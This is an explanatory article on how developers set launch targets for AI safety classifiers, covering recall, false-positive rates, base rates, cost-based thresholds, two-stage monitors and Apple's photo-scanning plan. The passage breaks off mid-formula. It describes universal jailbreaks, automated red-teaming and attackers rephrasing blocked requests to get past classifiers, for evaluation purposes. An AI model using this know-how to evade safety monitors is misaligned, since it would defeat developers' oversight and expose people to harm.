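# How launch targets for safety classifiers are set: recall, false-positive rate and F1

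## What recall, false-positive rate, precision and F1 measure

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, an output or an account for a defined kind of harm, so that a larger system can block, flag or restrict it. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and messaging platforms use these classifiers to detect fraud, bullying, help with cyberattacks or weapons, and sexual material involving children. All classifiers let some harmful items through and flag some harmless ones, such as a bank's genuine warning about a scam or a security engineer's question about her own server. Before launch, the developer has to decide how much of each error to tolerate, and usually expresses that decision using one or more of four measures: recall, false-positive rate, precision and F1. All four are calculated from the same counts, but they behave very differently on real traffic.

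Such a classifier can run at several points in a product. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator, OpenAI runs text classifiers on the user's request, image classifiers on any uploaded picture, and a last check on the finished image before the user sees it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's classifier for its Gemini models, which reads only the incoming prompt and looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an earlier system that scored prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its replacement, a classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

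Other safeguards cover more than a single exchange. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two for the company's flagship model: classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, and stricter refusals for accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a safeguard that pools warning signs across conversations, and tighter limits for users OpenAI predicts are under 18.

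Error rates are measured per item, and where a classifier is placed determines what counts as one item. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a person who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

### The four cells

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The prevalence, or share of requests that are harmful, is 0.01%. The service's classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Each request falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flags it.

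| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 (true positives, TP) | 99,990 (false positives, FP) |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 9,899,010 (true negatives, TN) |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |

The measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 950 / 1,000 = 95%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 5%.
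- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 99,990 / 9,999,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 950 / 100,940 = 0.94%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.02.

So a classifier that finds 19 of every 20 harmful requests is also wrong in more than 99 of every 100 flags on the same day's traffic. Both can be true because recall and precision have different denominators. Recall is calculated from the column of harmful requests and the false-positive rate from the column of harmless ones, while precision is calculated from the top row, which contains flagged requests of both kinds.

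That mixture carries over to F1, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. A harmonic mean lies close to the smaller of its two values. The ordinary average of 95% recall and 0.94% precision would be 48%, but their harmonic mean is 1.9%. F1 does not include true negatives, so the 9.9 million requests that the classifier correctly did not flag have no effect on it.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be misleading when harmful requests are rare. In the example it is 99.0%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99.99%, because only one request in ten thousand is harmful. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) rejects accuracy as a sufficient measure because, when most records are harmless, the correct negatives can hide a large amount of missed harm.

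### Score threshold and launch criterion

A classifier gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). When the developer lowers the threshold, recall and the false-positive rate can each rise or stay the same, but neither can fall. Each threshold gives one pair of these values, and the ROC curve plots the pairs for all thresholds. The developer can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but needs a better classifier to get a better curve.

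A classifier's scores can separate harmful from harmless messages perfectly, yet the classifier can still miss harmful ones if its cut-off is too high. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. A software company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned and paid for the study. In the gambling category, every harmful English message received a higher risk score than every harmless one, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. On that test set, a lower cut-off would have caught all of them without flagging any harmless messages.

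A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that deployment often requires a false-positive rate below 1%, and examines how classifiers perform at such rates when they reason step by step before answering. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, one fine-tuned safety classifier had a recall of 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. A developer who compared the two versions on accuracy would have picked the one that misses more harmful content at the false-positive rate the product needs.

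The launch criterion is a different kind of number from the threshold. It is a value, fixed before testing, that the classifier must reach before the developer releases the product it protects. The two are easy to confuse because both come up in the same calculation. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, chose the threshold that gave the smallest weighted sum of errors on their validation data. They gave false flags on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false flags on harmless questions that merely resemble attacks a weight of 2. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for their classifiers so that these refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. (A rate of this kind counts all flags, right and wrong, but where nearly everything is harmless it is almost the same as the false-positive rate.)

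Neither procedure shows whether the result is good enough. A weighted sum has a minimum even for a bad classifier, and any classifier whose threshold can move freely can meet a 0.1% refusal rate, though it may have to miss most of the harm to do so.

A launch criterion closes that gap, because a classifier can fail it at every threshold. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a video service for children that sends flagged clips to human reviewers and might require at least 80% recall and at least 60% precision for violence. At exactly those values, the classifier misses three violent clips for every eight harmless ones it flags. Developers choose such values based on risk tolerance, costs and review capacity. The paper adds that the developer should check both values on labelled data representative of deployment,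 a condition that is essential for precision.

### The same classifier at two prevalences

Offline validation, which measures a classifier on a labelled test set before release, rarely uses a set in which one item in ten thousand is harmful. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical service tests the same classifier on 10,000 requests, of which 1,200 (12%) are harmful. The classifier flags 1,140 of the harmful requests and 88 of the 8,800 harmless ones.

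| | Test set, 12% harmful | Production, 0.01% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 93% | 0.94% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Nothing about the classifier has changed between the columns. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the relation from Bayes' theorem. Write R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and p for prevalence. Then:

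precision = R × p / (R × p + F × (1 − p))

p affects precision, and therefore F1, but not recall or the false-positive rate, which are each defined within one class. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by R / F, which is 95 in the example. On the test set, this raises the odds from 12:88 to about 13:1. In production, it raises them from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. For half of the flags in production to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.0095%.

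This is the base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson described in 2000 for intrusion detection, the search for break-ins among the ordinary events on a computer network. Erbacher (2022) revisited Axelsson's paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that the field still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be.

Published results for safety classifiers show the same effect. On English test sets that were half harmful and half harmless, Tuzhykov found F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.96 for the six categories of harm. He then computed precision for traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, using the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range for both error rates. The resulting lower bounds on precision ranged from 8% to 20%. In three of the categories, the classifier had flagged no harmless messages, so its measured precision was 100%, but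 each category had fewer than 120 harmless messages, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of around 3%.

A test set can also be mostly harmful, unlike production traffic. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports the four cells for Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless items. The model flagged 4,241 of the harmful items and 29 of the harmless ones, which gives a recall of 74%, a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a precision of 99.3%. The precision is this high almost entirely because most of the items are harmful. At the prevalence of the constructed service, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.15%.

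Brabec and colleagues recommend a test set with enough items of both classes to measure recall and the false-positive rate well, from which the developer can calculate precision for any prevalence. They advise against matching the prevalence of real traffic. If one item in ten thousand is harmful, a set of 10,000 would hold a single harmful item, and a recall measured on one item is worthless. They also show that a change in prevalence can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1, so even a comparison between products depends on the test set's mix of harmful and harmless items.

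Calculating precision requires a prevalence, which developers seldom know exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore proposes using a range of plausible values. In its example of fraud attempts in calls and other interactions, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4% if one interaction in a thousand is an attack. If one in ten thousand were an attack, precision would be about 8%.

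### Why test results and production performance still differ

Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to a new prevalence provided that the harmful items in production are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the test, and that the same is true of the harmless items. Classifiers often perform differently on real traffic than in offline validation because this condition fails.

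A single false-positive rate averages over very different items. Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study a probe, a small model that classifies text using the main model's internal activations. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts from ordinary use, 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. If these security questions grew from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the overall rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.3% without any change in the classifier.

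The mismatch between test cases and production traffic can make test results look better or worse than results in production. Many developers deliberately fill their tests with hard cases. OpenAI did this when testing Astra's own answers, and the Astra system card says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

Recall can fall far more when a classifier meets new kinds of requests. One of the older probe designs in the Gemini study missed 10% of short attack prompts and 88% of very long ones, which its training data did not include. Tuzhykov found that recall also depended on who wrote the message. Tuteliq Detect flagged 95.1% of messages written by a perpetrator but only 63.6% of messages in which a third party reported ongoing harm. He sent the reports without the optional settings that the service offers for such cases, so the second figure may understate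 the recall it can reach. Still, a platform whose users mostly report harm done to others would see recall far below the headline figure.

Users can also adapt by rephrasing blocked requests and trying again, so recall on a fixed set of past attacks is at best weak evidence of recall on future ones. The probe selected for Gemini missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks and 42% of the prompts from automated red-teaming, in which another model tried to get harmful requests past it. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

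Every measure treats the test set's labels as correct, but some labels are wrong. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain part of the poor results in their tests. Tuzhykov's first batch of test messages included pairs in which a small edit was supposed to make a harmful message harmless. A language model acting as judge found the harmful element still present in 38 of 71 such edits from one of his two main generators, and he had them regenerated. Errors like these matter most when the target is strict. If one in a thousand items labelled harmless is really harmful, and the classifier correctly flags 95% of those, a true false-positive rate of 1% would appear as 1.09%, which hardly matters, but a true rate of 0.1% would appear as almost 0.2%.

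Results in one language are a poor guide to results in another, so languages missing from the test set are a further source of error. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of safety models scored highest in English, and concludes that tests centred on English are misleading about performance in languages with little training data. Tuzhykov found no such drop in recall for Ukrainian, which was 92.6% on original Ukrainian text and 88.6% on English. The false-positive rate was higher in Ukrainian, at 4.3% against 1.3%, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

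After release, a developer can correct some of these estimates, but precision is much easier to check than recall because reviewers need only look at what the classifier has flagged. When OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reported that human reviewers had confirmed that 72% of the production images it flagged were previously unknown material of that kind. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reported that, compared with OpenAI's existing system, the new classifier could cut the images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones, which makes each flag about twice as likely to be right. That comparison doesn't establish recall, since both systems might miss the same images.

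Measuring recall in production requires searching the traffic that the classifier did not flag. In the constructed service, that traffic contains 50 harmful requests among 9.9 million, or one in about 198,000. Reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged requests would have a 5% chance of finding even one.

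## How targets are derived from risk tolerance, costs and review capacity

A developer can derive a launch criterion from the cost of each type of error, from a fixed limit on one of the two error rates, or from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. This section applies each method to the hypothetical service, which receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The examples also assume that one in every 100,000 harmful requests that the service answers leads to a severe harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and that the service holds every flagged request until a human reviewer has checked it.

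### Weighing the cost of each error

Whether to flag a request depends on how likely it is to be harmful and on what each mistake would cost. Write q for the probability that the request is harmful, C_FP for the cost of a false flag and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Flagging costs (1 − q) × C_FP on average, and not flagging costs q × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

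Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too.

Suppose a severe event does $500 million of damage. Since one miss in 100,000 leads to such an event, a miss costs $5,000 on average. If a false flag costs $5 in reviewer time and inconvenience to the user, the formula gives a threshold of 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1%. The service should therefore flag a request even if it is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

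Only the ratio of the two costs affects the result, so a developer that does not want to put a monetary value on a severe event can instead decide how many false flags it would accept to avoid one miss, here 1,000. At the service's prevalence, lowering the threshold is then worthwhile as long as recall rises by at least one percentage point for every 0.1 percentage points added to the false-positive rate. Google DeepMind weighted false flags ten times as heavily as missed attacks for its Gemini classifier, which implies the same trade-off if the weights apply to error rates.

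It is easy to measure costs from different baselines by mistake. Elkan criticises the cost table in a published German credit dataset because it charges the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. A safety team would make a similar mistake if it counted reviewer time as a cost of false flags only, because reviewers spend time on correct flags too. When a miss costs $5,000, this makes almost no difference. But if a miss cost only $5, as it might for spam, and reviewer time made up $4 of the $5 cost of a false flag, the simple formula would give a threshold of 50%, while the correct threshold would be 83%.

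The formula also needs a probability, and a classifier's raw score often isn't one. Elkan shows how to convert a probability that is correct at one prevalence into the correct probability at another. If the developer trained the classifier on data that were half harmful, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 1% on the service's traffic, and the 0.1% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.91. A developer that applied 0.1% directly to the scores would flag far too much. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, setting the threshold from costs alone is safe only if the data are representative and plentiful and the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies.

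*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the launch decision, comparing the cost of releasing an unsafe model with the cost of an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, a test without failures must therefore make an unsafe model 100 times less likely relative to a safe one. This takes at least 915 trials for a harm rate of one in 100 and 92,097 for one in 10,000.

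### Fixing a limit on one error

Often nobody knows the costs well enough to use them. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, describes an alternative called Neyman-Pearson classification. The developer fixes the highest rate it can tolerate for one type of error, then makes the other type as rare as possible within that limit.

Review capacity often sets such a limit. Suppose the service's reviewers can handle 5,000 flags a day. If about 950 of these are correct, the other 4,050 can be false positives, which is 0.04% of the 9,999,000 harmless requests. At 95% recall, the classifier produces about 20 times as many flags as the reviewers can handle. The developer has to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate falls to 0.04%, which lowers recall to 80%.

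Meeting the limit on a test set does not guarantee meeting it on real traffic. If the limit is 0.04% and the developer sets the threshold so that the classifier flags four of 10,000 harmless test requests, the measured rate meets the limit, but there is roughly an even chance that the true rate exceeds it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure in simulations and proposes the "umbrella algorithm", which works with any classifier that gives scores. The developer ranks the scores of harmless items kept out of training and moves the threshold up the ranking until the chance of exceeding the limit is acceptably small. If the developer accepts at most a 5% chance in this example, the classifier must not flag any of the 10,000 items, because even one flag would leave a 9% chance that the true rate is too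 high. The stricter threshold lowers recall somewhat, but the loss is smaller with a larger test set.

An advantage of the Neyman-Pearson method is that its threshold does not depend on prevalence. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), which applies the method to classifying text, gives an example in which the limit for misclassifying one class, the protected class, is 5%. When the other class became twice as common as the protected one, the threshold that minimised total errors moved and misclassified 25.7% of the protected class. The Neyman-Pearson threshold did not change and kept that error at 5%.

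Reviewers' workload depends on traffic as well as the false-positive rate. If the service's traffic doubled, a false-positive rate of 0.04% would produce 8,000 false flags a day, so the developer would have to halve the limit or hire more reviewers. The limit must also apply to the right unit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) considers a monitor that scores an answer repeatedly while a model is writing it. The paper counts a safe answer as a false alarm if any score crosses the threshold. If the monitor checks each answer 100 times and its errors are independent, a limit of 0.04% per answer allows a false-positive rate of only 0.0004% per check.

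### Starting from a tolerated amount of harm

A limit on false positives leaves open whether the recall that remains is good enough. To answer that, the developer needs an estimate of the harm that would occur with no classifier:

permitted miss rate = tolerated harm / expected harm with no classifier

The service receives 365,000 harmful requests a year. If it answered them all, and one in 100,000 led to severe harm, the developer could expect 3.65 severe events a year. If the developer tolerates 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, the classifier can miss at most 0.2 / 3.65, or about 5.5%, of harmful requests, so it needs a recall of about 94.5%. With a recall of 80%, the developer could expect 0.73 events a year. If events occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 52% at that recall, compared with 18% at the tolerated level.

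The expected harm should include only what the product adds. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, recommends that developers estimate the likelihood and impact of each kind of misuse, accounting for tools that attackers already have. If half of the 3.65 events would have happened anyway, the product adds about 1.8, and a recall of 89% is enough to reduce that to 0.2. This adjustment is reasonable, but it gives the developer a reason to overestimate how good the alternatives are.

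The company has to choose the tolerance of 0.2 itself, because no formula supplies it. NIST gives no number and tells developers to consider risk in light of their organisation's own tolerance, which may reflect legal obligations. People outside the company may well disagree with its choice, particularly if they would bear the harm, but they can only do so if the company has written the number down.

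### Writing the launch specification

The tolerance sets a minimum for recall, and review capacity sets a maximum for the false-positive rate. If several thresholds satisfy both, the developer can use costs to choose between them. A launch specification for the service might look like this:

| Item | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One request | The harm estimate is per answered request |
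| Recall | At least 94.5% | 0.2 tolerated events out of 3.65 |
| False-positive rate | At most 0.04% | 5,000 flags a day |
| Score threshold | The same for both rates, fixed before the final test | A different threshold for each rate would hide the trade-off |
| Uncertainty | The pessimistic end of each range must pass | A finite test set can flatter a classifier |
| Traffic | 10 million requests a day, 1,000 harmful | A change in either figure changes the targets |
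| Failure | No release without a written decision by a named executive | The developer settles this before it knows the result |

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by stating the requirements their safeguards must meet, preferably along with the attackers they expect and their other assumptions. Developers can take requirements from existing policies. For example, a rule against using a model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Developers then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence. But its example of a requirement contains no error rate, and read literally, any classifier that ever missed an attack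 would fail it. Developers still have to specify an acceptable error rate to make the requirement testable.

Microsoft's internal rules come closer to a numerical specification, though teams choose the numbers themselves. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022) requires teams to define "Responsible Release Criteria" for performance measures and types of error, then write an evaluation plan and run the evaluation. Teams must also document acceptable error rates for the whole system and identify any uses that call for lower rates of false positives or false negatives.

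Missing a criterion does not automatically stop a release under these rules. If a system cannot meet its reliability and safety criteria, the team must reassess what the system is for and update the documentation. For criteria on human oversight, the team and its reviewers agree on a plan to manage the gap until the team can close it. In certain sensitive uses with extra requirements, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews the failure and decides how to proceed, and the team must document any change to the criteria. The standard therefore allows teams to change a target but makes it harder to do so unnoticed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which covers 2025 and 2026, also describes a central process for checking that teams have dealt with the risks before release.

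### When the classifier misses the target

At a false-positive rate of 0.04%, the service's classifier has 80% recall, well below the required 94.5%. The developer has several options, which differ in what they would take:

| Response | What it would take to get from 0.73 expected events a year to 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Hold the launch | Nothing more, since an unreleased product causes no events |
| Retrain the classifier | Cut misses from 200 a day to about 55 without more false flags |
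| Narrow the product | Remove features that attract about 73% of harmful requests |
| Restrict access | Admit users who send about 27% of the harmful requests |
| Add reviewers | Review about 101,000 flags a day, so that the classifier can run at 95% recall |
| Record an exception | Nothing, because the developer accepts the 0.73 |
| Add a second stage | Reach 94.5% recall with no more than 5,000 flags a day |

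Delaying the launch is the safest choice for this harm, but it also withholds the product from everyone with a harmless use for it. A delay makes most sense when the developer has a realistic plan to fix the problem in the meantime, such as retraining and then testing the new version on fresh data. If the developer keeps testing new versions on the same data until one passes, that version may have passed by chance.

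Restricting access can reduce severe events and let reviewers handle a higher false-positive rate. If the developer released the product to a quarter of its users and they sent the same mix of requests, expected severe events would fall from 0.73 to 0.18. The same reviewers could also handle a false-positive rate of about 0.19%, so the developer could lower the threshold and gain recall. Restricting access works less well if people with harmful plans are the most eager to get in, which is an argument for checking users' identities or professions instead of admitting whoever applies first. Removing a feature has a similar effect, but people who used it harmlessly lose it too.

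Under the cost assumptions above, hiring 20 times as many reviewers would save more money than it cost. Raising recall from 80% to 95% would add about 96,000 false flags a day, costing $480,000, and would prevent 150 misses that would have cost $750,000. The harder problem might be recruiting and training so many people before the launch, or keeping them attentive when 99 of every 100 flags are wrong.

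An exception can be legitimate if it is temporary and the developer records the excess risk, the reason for accepting it and the date it ends. Even a three-month exception would use up most of the year's tolerance, since 0.18 events would be expected in that time. Raising the tolerance after the failed test instead would lead to the same launch but leave no record of a failure. In its draft, NIST allows developers to revise their plans when their risk tolerance changes, for example because they expect greater benefits. It also asks them to document in advance the concrete steps they will take if safeguards prove inadequate, which makes it harder to justify a higher tolerance by claiming new benefits just after a bad result.

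### Adding a second stage

A two-stage monitor screens all traffic with a classifier that takes little compute, then passes what it flags to a slower, more accurate one. For example, the first stage might have a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the second a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 4% on the requests that reach it.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
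| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 980 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by both stages | 951 | 4,000 |
| Combined rate | 95.06% recall | 0.04% false positives |

The combined recall is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.04%. Reviewers receive about 4,950 flags a day, of which 19% are correct, and the expected number of severe events is 0.18 a year. The service now meets both targets, and the expensive classifier runs on only about 1% of traffic.

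The second stage cannot catch anything the first stage lets through, so the first stage needs a very high recall. The service's original classifier, with 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, would be a poor first stage because the second stage would need a recall of 99.5% to keep combined recall above 94.5%. Lowering the original classifier's threshold to send more requests to the second stage would be better, if the developer can afford the computing cost.

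These multiplications work only if the developer measures the second stage on requests that the first stage has flagged. Harmless requests that reach the second stage tend to look suspicious, perhaps because they mention malware or explosives. A second stage that wrongly flags 4% of ordinary harmless requests may flag a much larger share of these. In the worst case, it would repeat every mistake of the first stage, and the combined false-positive rate would be 1% instead of 0.04%, producing more flagged requests than the reviewers could handle. If both stages tend to catch the same obvious harmful requests, the combined recall is higher than the product of their separately measured recalls.

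Human reviewers also make errors. If they wrongly released 3% of the harmful requests they saw, overall recall would fall from 95.06% to 92.2%, and the service would miss its target again. The developer therefore has to test reviewers too, preferably at the speed and with the mix of cases they will face in practice.

### The harm estimate is usually a guess

The required recall of 94.5% looks precise, but it depends on the assumption that one answered harmful request in 100,000 leads to severe harm. For rare and serious harms there may be no past cases from which to estimate this probability. Varying it by a factor of ten in either direction changes the target completely:

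| Answered harmful requests that lead to severe harm | Expected events a year with no classifier | Required recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 | 94.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.365 | 45% |

At one in 2 million, the service would meet its tolerance with no classifier. The number of harmful requests is also uncertain, because the developer may know about them mainly through the classifier whose misses it is trying to estimate. An error in this number has the same effect on the required recall.

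The cost method has the same weakness, because the cost of a miss depends on the probability of severe harm. A limit on false positives avoids this weakness only by leaving the remaining harm out of the calculation. I think the estimate still has some use.

It at least shows which assumption the decision depends on. A developer can publish the target for a low, a middle and a high estimate and say which estimate it used.

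### One request or a whole campaign

Recall is a per-request rate, but a determined attacker sends many requests. Suppose an attacker sends 20 harmful requests to a classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, while the chance of getting all 20 is practically zero. If the misses are perfectly correlated, so that an attacker's requests all get through or all fail, both chances are 5%.

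Whether misses are independent or perfectly correlated, the average number of answered requests is one and the measured recall is the same. Independent misses are far more dangerous when a single answer is enough to do harm, as with an abusive image. If the attacker needs a long series of answers, as in planning a complex attack, correlated misses are far more dangerous. If the service's 1,000 daily harmful requests came from 50 people sending 20 each, perfectly correlated misses would give complete help to about 900 people a year, and independent misses to almost nobody.

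Real attacks probably fall in between. Suppose 4% of attackers have found a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets a protected model to answer most questions in a forbidden domain. If the classifier misses about 1% of everyone else's requests, overall recall is still 95%, but 22% of attackers get at least one answer and 4% get an answer to every request.

Banning accounts helps much more when the classifier's misses are independent of one another. Someone whose requests are caught 95% of the time will soon collect enough flags for a ban, whereas someone with a universal jailbreak may never be flagged. For harms that take many answers, a launch criterion therefore needs a measure of how hard it is to get a whole series of requests past the safeguards, which recall on separate requests does not measure.

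### From red-team effort to expected harm

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measures of a safeguard developers should use, and what thresholds correspond to a given level of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through one possible answer for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They measure how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and use this to estimate expected annual harm.

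Experts first write a set of requests that represents a path to large-scale harm. The developer then pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards and obtain useful answers to these requests. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. Members keep their accounts so that bans don't interrupt the test, and the developer adds the time they would have lost to bans, which it estimates with a separate team. Combining the curves gives E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Such a curve can reveal correlated misses, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak may spend many hours without getting any answers and then get them all quickly.

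The next step is to estimate how this delay changes the number of successful attacks. Clymer and colleagues calculate risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. If an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. The product's added risk is R with the protected model minus R with no model.

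As a simplified example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success if it lasts long enough and no chance otherwise.

| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Unprotected model | 60 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Protected model | 100 | 20% | 0.4 |

The safeguards add 40 days of evasion effort, and the protected model adds 0.2 successes a year. If 0.2 a year is tolerable, the launch criterion becomes 40 days of evasion effort. The calculation doesn't use recall, although a classifier with higher recall should usually make evasion slower.

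The developer in the example releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a fixed threshold, and continues red-teaming after release. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use the answers.

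The results depend heavily on expert estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence, so the model replaces a guess at the harm probability with guesses at other quantities. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, and assumes that attempts are independent and that time is the only obstacle the AI model affects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. Their one-month repair period would also be far too long for an attack that takes only a few days, a case they leave for future work.

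## Apple's photo-scanning plan: one wrongly flagged account in a trillion

In August 2021 Apple announced plans to search for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos that users in the United States stored in iCloud, its online storage service. Apple never released the feature, but the plan is an unusually well-documented case of a developer setting a false-positive target before designing a system to meet it. Apple's technical summary, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), gave the target as less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year. With a billion accounts, that would be at most one wrong flag every thousand years on average.

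Like the Neyman-Pearson method, Apple's approach starts from a limit on one type of error. Apple set the limit for whole accounts, but its matching software made errors on single photos, so Apple had to work out how the error rate per photo related to the error rate per account.

### How the system would have counted matches

The software, NeuralHash, converted each image into a number, called a hash, without judging what the image showed. It was designed to give resized, cropped or black-and-white copies of an image the same hash as the original. Before a photo went to iCloud, the user's device would compare its hash with an encrypted database of hashes from known abuse images. Apple could not legally hold those images, so it relied on child-safety organisations, including the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), to supply the hashes.

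The device could not determine whether a photo matched. It would encrypt the result together with a reduced version of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy, and upload both. Apple's servers could decrypt them only for matching photos, and only once the account had passed a set number of matches. Until then, the servers could not count the matches, because devices would mix in fake ones.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the matching images with a second hash, different from NeuralHash. Human reviewers would then look at the reduced copies. If they confirmed abuse material, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, and the user could appeal. The one-in-a-trillion target applied to the threshold alone, so the second hash and the reviewers were extra protection.

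### From an error per photo to an error per account

Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, soon warned that governments might use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). A week after the announcement, Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) explained how the company had chosen the threshold. Apple reported that it had compared 100 million photos containing no abuse material with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. It found none in a separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography.

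Apple assumed a worst-case rate of one in a million instead of using the measured rate of 3 in 100 million. It described this as a margin of two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one. It also assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest one that existed. On those assumptions, it expected to set the threshold at 30 matches.

The calculation is short if false matches are independent. An account with N photos and an error rate of p per photo has on average λ = N × p false matches, and the chance of k or more is at most

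λᵏ / k!

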